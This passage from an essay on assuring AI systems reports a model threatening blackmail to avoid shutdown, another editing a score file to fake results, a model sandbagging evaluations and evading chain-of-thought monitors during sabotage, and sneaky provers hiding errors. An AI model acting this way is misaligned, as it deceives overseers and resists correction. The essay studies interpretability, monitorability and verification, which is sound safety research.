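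He had three doubts about this argument, one of them about scale. A logical program with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a 200-node Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another. With 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes, the network might be easier to understand. A doctor can also use the Bayesian network to estimate how likely it is that a patient has an infection, but the logical program may have no way to do this.

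He also doubted that labels like "logic-based" predict transparency very well, since programmers can use different methods to express the same beliefs about the world. A Bayesian network whose nodes don't correspond to any human concept may be no easier to read than a neural network.

His other doubt was about the user interface, because the same system may be clear through one interface and confusing through another. He mentioned Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft that an American warship shot down in 1988, partly because the ship's missile system had an unclear interface. Transparency therefore depends on the tools people use to inspect a system as well as on the system itself, and researchers can improve those tools without changing the system.

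Inspection is still valuable despite these doubts, but they weaken the case for preferring a whole family of methods. A large rule-based system could use up the extra investment and still be as hard to understand as a neural network.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that people have to give up accuracy to get transparency, particularly with structured data, such as a table with columns for age and blood pressure. With data like this, she says, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. A well-known chart of the trade-off, from a DARPA research programme, was not based on data and had no units on its axes.

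Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the best and worst methods differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading their models, finding and correcting errors in the data, and trying again. The most accurate models they found were simple.

Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a program courts use to predict new arrests. A model with three rules, which uses only a person's age and number of past crimes, is just as accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. A judge would notice this straight away in a model with three rules, but Rudin suspects that many judges who use COMPAS don't know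 it. She thinks courts use the complicated program partly because nobody has found a way to make money from the simple one.

Rudin doesn't think that adding an explanation to an opaque model solves the problem. If the explanation always matched the model, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and nobody knows which. Some explanations also leave out too much. One popular method highlights the parts of a picture that a network relied on. In Rudin's example, it highlights nearly the same areas to explain why the picture might show a husky as to explain why it might show a flute.

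Rudin's evidence is convincing for decisions like bail, and the hospital should take it seriously too. If a few readable rules recommend doses as accurately as a neural network, the hospital has little reason to buy the network. But Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in image recognition, and there she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Nobody has built a readable model that can write software or hold a conversation as well as current language models. For these systems, the remaining option is the other half of Muehlhauser's suggestion, making opaque methods easier to read.

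### What researchers can explain

Interpretability is research that explains what the internal parts of a learned system compute. A complete explanation is possible for a small enough network. For example, the two-unit network that added ReLU(x1 − x2) to ReLU(x2 − x1) outputs the absolute difference between its two inputs. Anyone who knows this can predict every output without running the network.

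Trained networks are messier, even when they are very small. For example, the single-layer transformers that Gross and colleagues studied matched their explanation only approximately. In a forum discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one participant informally estimated that explanations of tiny parts of a model typically account for about 20% to 50% of what they are meant to explain.

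One difficulty is superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has units. For example, two numbers are enough to represent three concepts, with "cat" as (1, 0), "car" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "rain" as (−0.5, −0.87). If the first number is −0.5, the concept could be "car" or "rain", so that number alone doesn't identify the concept. Amodei writes that this is why most single units in language models looked like an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

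Researchers made progress with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. Many of these patterns, called features, correspond to something people recognise, such as hesitation or "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million would be at most 3%.

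Researchers can also trace circuits, which are groups of features that affect one another. When a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin. *J-Space* (2026) describes earlier work in which Anthropic traced hidden reasoning steps and rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Amodei said in 2025 that people had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

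Partial explanations can be useful. In one experiment at Anthropic, a team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, and interpretability tools helped some of them.

### Reading words inside Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* described a new tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. The lens turns such a list into words.

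To build it, researchers measure how a small change in the numbers at one layer affects the numbers at the last layer, which determine the next token. The accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, defines this as

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

where h is the list of numbers at the chosen layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. They take the average over a thousand texts. Suppose a certain pattern makes the word "spider" a little more likely in text after text, whatever the text is about. The lens then labels this pattern "spider". Without the averaging, it would also pick up patterns that happened to make "spider" more likely in one particular text.

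Anthropic's researchers then asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens showed it partway through the layers. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This shows that the pattern affected the answer and did not just accompany it. Nobody could perform this kind of check on COMPAS. In another test, replacing the "France" pattern with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

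The paper tests this more systematically by asking the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers divided the internal pattern for each concept into a part the lens can read and a remainder. Swapping in the readable part of another concept's pattern put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping in the remainder did so in only 5%, although the remainder accounted for about 93% of the pattern. The researchers mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and confirmed the main results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

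The lens reads only a small part of the model's activity. The readable patterns, which Anthropic calls the J-space, include a few dozen concepts at a time and never account for more than 10% of the variation in that activity. The lens is mostly limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and in roughly the first third of the layers it produces mostly meaningless words. When the researchers removed the readable patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

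In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and finds that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these patterns and others like them, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good record on this test therefore seems to have depended partly on internal signs that the situation was staged, which a tester could not have known from the outputs alone.

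The lens also helped in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and the lens showed the word "manipulation" while the model typed the false numbers. In a third case, researchers had trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code. The lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" even when the model's output looked unremarkable, and it did not show them in an unmodified model.

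In these examples the lens found something, but a safety case would also need an estimate of how often it misses a problem. Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that it could. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, using information about the language that the swap had not affected. A well-practised harmful behaviour might work in the same way, without any suspicious words for the lens to find.

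### Whether inspection can rule out deception

The hardest case for interpretability is a deceptive AI, which behaves well in order to hide a different goal. Such a system can write whatever people want to read, but its internal calculations would probably be much harder to fake. This is the main reason to hope that inspecting those calculations will reveal deception that behavioral tests miss.

In 2025, Amodei compared interpretability to a medical scanner and said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years it would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei worried that powerful AI might arrive first, possibly in 2026 or 2027.

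In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) replied that no current line of research was likely to produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to hold the view he was criticising. He agreed that looking only at behaviour has serious flaws, but thought people held interpretability to a lower standard. Superposition and errors in existing tools prevent confident conclusions even if the model is not trying to hide anything. He first presented his post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then corrected this because Amodei had not claimed that.

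Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei hoped for a tool that finds most problems, while Nanda wanted one that misses almost none, and suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A scanner that found nine out of ten faults would be a great success by Amodei's standard but would fall well short of Nanda's. High assurance requires a standard closer to Nanda's, at least when a failure could be catastrophic.

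Showing that something is absent is also much harder than finding it. If researchers find a circuit that makes a model lie, they can switch it off and see whether the lying stops. If they find no such circuit, one may still exist in a part they don't understand. One participant in the discussion of Nanda's post suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another replied that the parts researchers claim to understand may contain more than they think, and that many small pieces that each make sense may do something unexpected together. The proposal is not yet practical, because nobody understands close to 99.9% of a large model. Cryptographic theory also allows for hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection could find, even with full access to the parameters.

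Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth funding as one of several imperfect safeguards. Its errors may differ from those of other methods, so it could catch some of what they miss. But as with separately written versions of a program, there is little reason to assume their errors are independent of each other. A model that is unusually good at hiding its goals from tests might also be harder to inspect.

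His own team has accordingly moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods that it can check on practical tasks, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he praised probes, simple programs that learn to detect one particular thing from a model's internal activity, as a boring technique that works. His interviewer, Wiblin, summarised the new aim as picking up 90% of the concepts that a model is using 90% of the time. If a dangerous concept were no harder to detect than any other, a method that achieved this would miss it about one time in five. Such a method would be very useful for monitoring a model that people also test and restrict in other ways, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model has no dangerous goals.

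### How far people can rely on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than the models' internal activity. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring its actions alone. Monitorability here means how well an observer can tell from this evidence what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm.

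A chain of thought is a kind of self-explanation, so it may not be faithful. Nanda gives a reason to expect it to contain useful information anyway: a model working at the limit of its abilities probably needs to write down intermediate steps to use them later. This reason doesn't apply to easy steps, which a model can do without writing them down. When Anthropic's researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

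*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring models' written reasoning but warned that this lets some misbehaviour through and that later decisions by developers might make it less effective. For a while, the evidence was encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at following instructions to change how they reason in writing, and a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily use it to mislead a monitor.

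Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports worse results six months later, from OpenAI's tests of reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. When told that OpenAI was monitoring its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

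OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and took this to mean that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

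OpenAI also stressed that most of these results came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is some evidence that Astra behaves better. But if the system that raised the flags relied on written reasoning, part of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

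The design of the models may make this worse. Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends its numbers through the same layers several times, so it can do more calculation before it writes each token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

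In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes of the trend. Models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to the architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text from other models can both make a model better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI measured these two abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, and concluded that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

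Developers may be able to slow or reverse part of this decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. For example, if a model is equally likely to recommend either of two doses, reasoning that settles which one it will recommend provides one bit, and reasoning that is irrelevant to the choice provides none. The method avoids rewarding the model for satisfying a monitor, which could teach the model to hide things from that monitor.

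In tests on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, this method improved monitorability in all three. With other models, it made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning. These results are encouraging, but reasoning can reveal what a model will do without revealing why. For example, a doctor who reads "I will recommend 10 units" knows which dose the model will recommend but can't judge from that statement whether the dose is right.

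## Whether people can judge the evidence

Human assessability requires that competent people can judge the safety evidence for themselves, not just predict what a system will do. They must be able to reject bad evidence as well as accept good evidence, because their agreement is not evidence for a claim if the argument would have convinced them just as easily had the claim been false.

Transparency does not guarantee that people can judge the evidence. Suppose the drug pump's manufacturer publishes its program and every rule in it is readable. A programmer who can follow the rules may not know how much painkiller stops a patient's breathing, and a doctor who knows that may not be able to read the program, so either could study the pump and still be unable to judge whether it is safe. A formal proof does not guarantee it either. The engineers' original proof about the pump was correct, but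 it would have reassured anyone who overlooked the words "clock hour".

People can also judge some claims about systems that are mostly opaque. An inspector who understands the lift's door lock can confirm that the motor never runs with a door unlocked, without knowing anything about the camera's network.

### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859, and it was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper.

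Reading the proof at one line every ten seconds would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work. A version in ordinary mathematical prose would not help much. Alpöge first said that it ran to over 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

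The hypothesis itself is short. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the endless sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

When s is 2, for example, the sum is about 1.645. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, including those for which the sum does not settle on a value. More than a year before Alpöge's announcement, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described how they had added the theory of this function to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. In words, the statement is:

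*For every complex number s other than 1, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

To judge whether this Lean statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, a reader has to think about details such as "other than 1". The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib gives it an arbitrary one there. Excluding 1 keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

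The reader also needs to know that Mathlib's ζ is the right function, and its definition is more roundabout than the sum. But Mathlib contains proofs that ζ equals the sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1, so a mathematician can be confident about the definition without working through it.

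So people have to judge the statement, its definitions and the checker, and can leave the 17 million lines unread.

### Checking it in a day

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers wrote a small file containing only the statement and relying only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. This comparison protects against libraries that change what a symbol means, as some of Sonny's "2 + 2 = 5" files did.

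In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) listed the checks he ran at MIT. The proof consists of 175,187 files and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition in them. The independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Two checks were still running that evening, one comparing the statements and one using Lean's own kernel. The communities reported the next day that both had succeeded.

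Earlier in the year, both Lean's kernel and nanoda had accepted Ramana Kumar's bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, so agreement between those two was not enough. The communities also used two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof if set theory is consistent. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) says he had only just finished con-leche when Alpöge made his announcement. He wrote it because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner had not seen a model do this unless asked. Someone still has to check the proof about con-leche and trust the computer that runs it.

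Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. This leaves out the statement. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain of the result before the communities finished, but warned that people have to make sure Lean is "proving the thing that you want it to be proving", according to a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

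### Verified but not understood

By early December 2026, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had been formally verified, but nobody fully understood it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize, and its president said that the rules dated from before AI. Alpöge also claims a more general result about a family of related functions, but the communities' statement certifies only the classical hypothesis.

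Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering a large area of the mathematics around it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state.

Authors have doubted their own proofs before. In 2019, Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, finished a proof so complicated that he wasn't sure it was right. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that he asked whether Lean could check it.

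On the same day as Alpöge's proof, Alessandro Masullo released a rival one, an unfinished draft of about 900 pages that he had written without AI over almost 12 years. Masullo said it had many imperfections, but Conrad, who had supervised his doctorate, thought it was credible and had no major gaps. Readers can make this kind of judgement because they understand the plan of the argument. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians could repair because the plan was sound. If someone found a bad step in Alpöge's proof, it would be much harder to say whether the rest could still hold.

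The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists certainty and understanding among the qualities mathematicians value in proofs. People may understand Alpöge's proof sooner than its length suggests, because he suspects that most of it is unnecessary. Datta (2026) writes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has compressed it to about 76,000 lines, which would take about five weeks to read at ten seconds a line. Datta doesn't name the team, so this figure needs confirmation.

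Understanding a safety proof matters most when one of its assumptions is slightly wrong. A computer can list the assumptions, such as "each dose is at most 2 units", without anyone reading the proof, but the list does not show how much goes wrong if one of them is false. Anyone who understands the pump's short proof can quickly work out the effect of a worn valve. If nobody understood the proof, engineers would need a new theorem to find this out.

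### When the statement is the hard part

The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually easy claim to assess. It fits on one line, mathematicians have studied it since the nineteenth century, and it doesn't depend on any facts about the physical world. A claim about the safety of an AI system usually depends on a specification and a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), and people have to judge both.

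Suppose the pump gives a patient 10 units at the start of each hour, and the patient's body removes half of the drug every hour. Just after each dose, the amount in the body is 10 units, then 15, then 17.5, approaching 20. A proof checker can easily confirm that it never exceeds 20. But if the patient's kidneys are failing and the body removes only a tenth of the drug every hour, the amount approaches 100. The limit is the dose divided by the fraction removed each hour, and the proof is valid for either fraction. A doctor can see that "half" is the doubtful part if someone points out the assumption.

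An AI system that ran a whole hospital would need a far larger world model, covering other drugs, equipment, staff and what patients do when nobody is watching. Each specialist could judge only a small part of it, and some of the most dangerous mistakes might lie where one specialist's part meets another's. If developers used a neural network as the world model, people couldn't judge it by reading it. They would have to compare its predictions with what happens, so the limits of testing would apply again.

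Even a short statement can have this problem. "The system never causes serious harm" is shorter than the Riemann hypothesis, but the definition of "serious harm" might run to millions of lines. People can leave a long proof to the checker, but they have to judge the definition themselves.

Mathematicians could identify the zeta function from two facts they all accept, but nobody has a similar list for the right definition of harm. Developers could test a definition on 1,000 cases that people have already judged. If it matched every judgment, the developers could be 95% confident that it was wrong in fewer than 0.3% of similar cases. But a powerful AI might create situations unlike any of the 1,000, and people would most need the definition to be right in those situations.

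### Experiments on reading specifications

Researchers often say that formal specifications make autonomous systems understandable, because a person can read the rules and judge whether they are good. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested whether people can do this. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how quantities change over time, such as "the robot always stays at least two metres from its opponent".

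The experiment had 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods. Each participant saw sets of rules for a player in a grid-based game of capture the flag, and judged whether following them would keep the player out of harm and allow it to complete its task. On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing on these yes-or-no judgements would give about 50%.

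Participants also tended to approve what they saw, so they did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. For example, a reader who approves 70% of specifications without really understanding any will be right about 70% of the valid ones and only 30% of the invalid ones. In safety work, approving an invalid specification is the worse error because it can kill someone, whereas rejecting a valid one usually only wastes time.

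Education and familiarity with formal methods both significantly affected the results. Siu and colleagues recommended better training and presentation, but wanted researchers to test these improvements before claiming again that specifications are easy for people to interpret.

Temporal logic is difficult partly because it resembles ordinary language without matching it. In linear temporal logic, a related notation, a rule applies only to the starting moment unless it includes an operator that means "always". Without that operator, a lift could satisfy the rule "if a door is unlocked, the motor is off" even if the motor ran with a door unlocked a second later. With the standard "until" operator, "the motor stays off until the doors are locked" also requires that the doors are eventually locked, which an English speaker might not expect. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) is about misconceptions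 of linear temporal logic.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), by Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues, reported a later experiment in which training did not solve the problem. Some participants practised actively, some practised and received feedback, and others did neither. Accuracy averaged 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

Professional assessors might do better than the people in these experiments, because they can spend months on a specification, discuss it with colleagues and use software to explore it. But any specification for a general-purpose AI would be much more complex than the rules of a small game. The results are a good reason to measure assessors' performance instead of assuming that experts can read formulas. For example, a regulator could secretly plant 20 errors in a specification. If the assessors found 12 of them, they would probably miss about 40%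 of real errors of the same kind.

### Certificates and small steps

With the right kind of evidence, people can judge far more than they could work out for themselves. A certificate is evidence that may be hard to find but is easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer without having to trust whoever supplied it.

*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes formal proofs in much the same way. People must still trust the checker and the computer, but anyone can write another checker and submit it to a public collection (Lean, 2026), which had 36 by December. The bigger limitation is that certificates require an exact claim, so no checker can certify that a piece of medical advice is wise.

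When there is no exact claim, people can divide an argument into steps small enough to judge one at a time. Alpöge's proof illustrates the arithmetic, although nobody needs to check it this way. It has 175,187 files, averaging about 97 lines each. At ten seconds a line, a reader could get through an average file in about 16 minutes, so 175,187 people could read the whole proof in a morning if each took one file.

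If one file contained an error and its reader had a 10% chance of missing it, the error would probably be caught. But if each reader also had a 1% chance of reporting an error that was not there, the organisers would receive about 1,750 false alarms. If each took an hour to deal with, one expert would need most of a working year. Giving every file to two readers would catch more errors but double the false alarms.

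When each reader checks only one step of an argument, they have to trust the other readers, and nobody checks whether the steps together support the main claim. Lean's kernel does this for a formal proof, but in an ordinary safety argument a word can change meaning between steps. One step might show that a system is "safe" because it does not reveal patients' records, and a later step might use "safe" to mean that its advice does not injure anyone. Each reader could approve the step they checked even though the conclusion was wrong.

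### Help from AI

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell which were correct. The prover earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, but these had to be correct in its helpful role and incorrect in its sneaky role.

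As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, because the same process had taught the prover to hide its mistakes in the latter. Readers therefore have to trust that the developer gave them the helpful version of the prover and that it stays helpful on new problems. The training also needs problems with known answers, which are easy to find in school mathematics but scarce for the questions people most need help with.

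People could instead ask a powerful AI for a program rather than an answer. The program should be specialised (it does only one job), transparent (people can read it) and verifiable (people can test it and prove things about it). If a hospital doesn't trust an AI to choose doses, it could ask the AI for a short program that calculates them. Doctors could then compare the program's doses with those given in past cases, and engineers could try to prove that no dose exceeds a limit.

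This makes some tricks harder. A rule that applied only to patients aged 47 who weigh 81 kilograms would look suspicious, because a sound method of calculating doses shouldn't need it. Developers could also divide the work among AIs. One would write a description of each part, several others would separately write code from that description, and another would turn the code back into a description. People could then look for problems where the results differ.

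People using the method must still take a lot on trust. Parts that look harmless on their own may do harm together, and several AIs may agree because they share a hidden goal. The method is also little help with tasks that may have no short program, such as that of the lift's camera.

Some versions of this idea would also use programs to predict how a careful person would judge each step of an argument, which would cover far more steps than people have time to judge. Developers could test these programs against real people's answers. But a program that predicted human judgement perfectly would also reproduce human mistakes. If it exactly imitated the participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment, it would approve invalid specifications as often as they did.

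It is probably more useful to have an AI search for situations that a specification allows but people would not want. Few doctors could find the mistake in a formula about clock hours, but almost any doctor could say whether the pump should be able to give 20 units within a few minutes. Because each case is concrete and in terms people understand, they can check it themselves without trusting the AI. If the AI finds nothing, though, they have to trust that it searched well and reported everything it found. Using AIs from competing developers would help, though they may miss some of the same problems.

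### Who has to be able to judge

The people who assess an AI system may be the developer's own staff, independent assessors or the public. Each group needs different things to judge the same system.

| People | Access they need | Competence they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Everything, including failed tests and abandoned versions | Knowledge of how the system works and of the place where people will use it |
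| Independent assessors | The specification, the world model, the full test records and the means to run their own tests | The same knowledge, plus practice at finding errors in other people's arguments |
| The public | The main claim in plain language, the assessors' findings and disagreements, and who paid them | Enough to decide whether the claim covers the harms they care about |

The developer's staff know the most, but they share one another's assumptions and usually want to release the product. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the Riemann announcement, which came the week its shares started trading on the Nasdaq. This hardly mattered, because the code was public and nobody had to rely on the company's claims.

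Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose claim he was checking. This isn't a serious weakness, because the checkers are ordinary programs whose results don't depend on who runs them, and dozens of people compiled the same code. It would have been one if Claude had judged whether a definition of harm was adequate, because nobody could confirm that opinion by rerunning a checker.

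AI developers can't always publish as much as Alpöge did. If they release the parameters of a dangerous model, other people can misuse it. If they publish all their tests, later models may learn the answers in training. Assessors may therefore have to work in private, and the public then has to rely on them.

Independence can also mean different things. In aviation software, the independent checker may be a colleague of the author in the same company. A colleague can catch an author's slip but is less likely to question an assumption that everyone in the company shares. An outside assessor might question it but may depend on the developer for future work or see only the records the developer chooses to provide. Assessors can reduce the developer's influence by choosing their own tests and publishing their conclusions without the developer's approval.

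Few assessors will be competent in everything. To judge the pump, a team needs at least a doctor, a programmer and someone who can read formal specifications. They also have to understand one another well enough to notice that they mean different things by "an hour". For a general-purpose AI, the team would need expertise in every field where a mistake could be disastrous.

Members of the public can't check most of this work, but they don't need technical training to see whether a claim about painkillers leaves out patients with weak kidneys, or to object to the level of risk the experts have accepted. They can also compare assessors if the results of planted-error tests are public, since a team that found 19 out of 20 errors deserves more confidence than one that found 12.

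## Systems that keep learning or change themselves

When MIRI interviewed Kathleen Fisher about verified software, Muehlhauser raised a question that Ken Frith had posted to a mailing list on safety-critical systems. Frith wrote that the thought of applying formal proofs to intelligent systems left him cold, and asked how anyone could give satisfactory assurance for something that changes itself as it learns.

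Systems that keep learning or change themselves are hard to assure because safety evidence usually applies to one version of a system. A test record describes the version tested, and a proof about a network's parameters applies only to those values. When the values change, people need a reason to think the old evidence still applies.

### Retraining, learning in use and designing a successor

How much of the evidence survives depends on who makes the change and when. The lift's camera network could change in three ways:

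- the manufacturer retrains it on new pictures and installs the new version in every lift;
- the network in each lift keeps adjusting its own parameters while people use the lift;
- an AI system designs a successor to replace it.

After retraining, the manufacturer can collect new evidence before anyone rides in the lift. Checks that a computer can run are easy to repeat. In the 2026 verification competition, for example, the best tools needed about six hours at most for the collision-avoidance networks, so engineers could retrain those networks every week and repeat the checks each time. The proof about the lift's door lock doesn't need repeating, because it doesn't depend on the camera.

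The operating record is harder to renew. If the manufacturer has 1,000 lifts in service and retrains their network every month, the lifts run for a total of about 730,000 hours between updates. By the 3/n rule, a month without failures shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 243,000 hours. Ten years of months without failures do not improve this figure unless the manufacturer has reason to think that each version is at least as good as the last. The method that Bloomfield and Rushby describe for aircraft, in which each year's record supports the next, has the same difficulty. Engineers can use last year's flights as evidence about this year's software only if it is the same software or they understand what they changed.

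The manufacturer can at least run the old and new networks on a month of stored pictures and have people look at every disagreement. This is manageable if the networks disagree on 2,000 pictures out of 10 million. The review will show where the new version has got worse, but not which pictures both versions get wrong.

When a network learns during use, there is no pause for such checks. The 1,000 copies also turn into 1,000 different networks, so the manufacturer can't add their hours together. And the users supply the training data. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and said it would get smarter as people talked to it. In less than a day, malicious users had trained it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated this, but tests of the released version could not have measured what users would teach it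 afterwards.

Engineers can sometimes limit what a system can learn and prove that a property holds for anything it learns within that limit. Suppose the drug pump learns how much painkiller each patient needs, but can't set a dose above 2 units. The proof about the pump relied only on each dose being at most 2 units, so it still holds whatever the pump learns. Nobody knows a similar limit on the parameters of the lift's camera network that would separate good versions from bad ones.

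A successor may have a completely different design, so that most of the old evidence does not apply to it. If that successor designs another, and so on, people may not have time to examine each one. This possibility worried MIRI most and was the main reason it wanted proofs.

### How errors accumulate over revisions

Suppose that each time a system revises itself, it has an independent 1% chance of introducing a fatal error. The chance that n revisions all avoid one is 0.99^n, which is 90% for 10 revisions, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. For 1,000 revisions to have a 95% chance of success, each could have at most about a one in 20,000 chance of introducing a fatal error. To show from experience that errors were that rare, developers would need to see about 60,000 revisions in a row without a fatal error.

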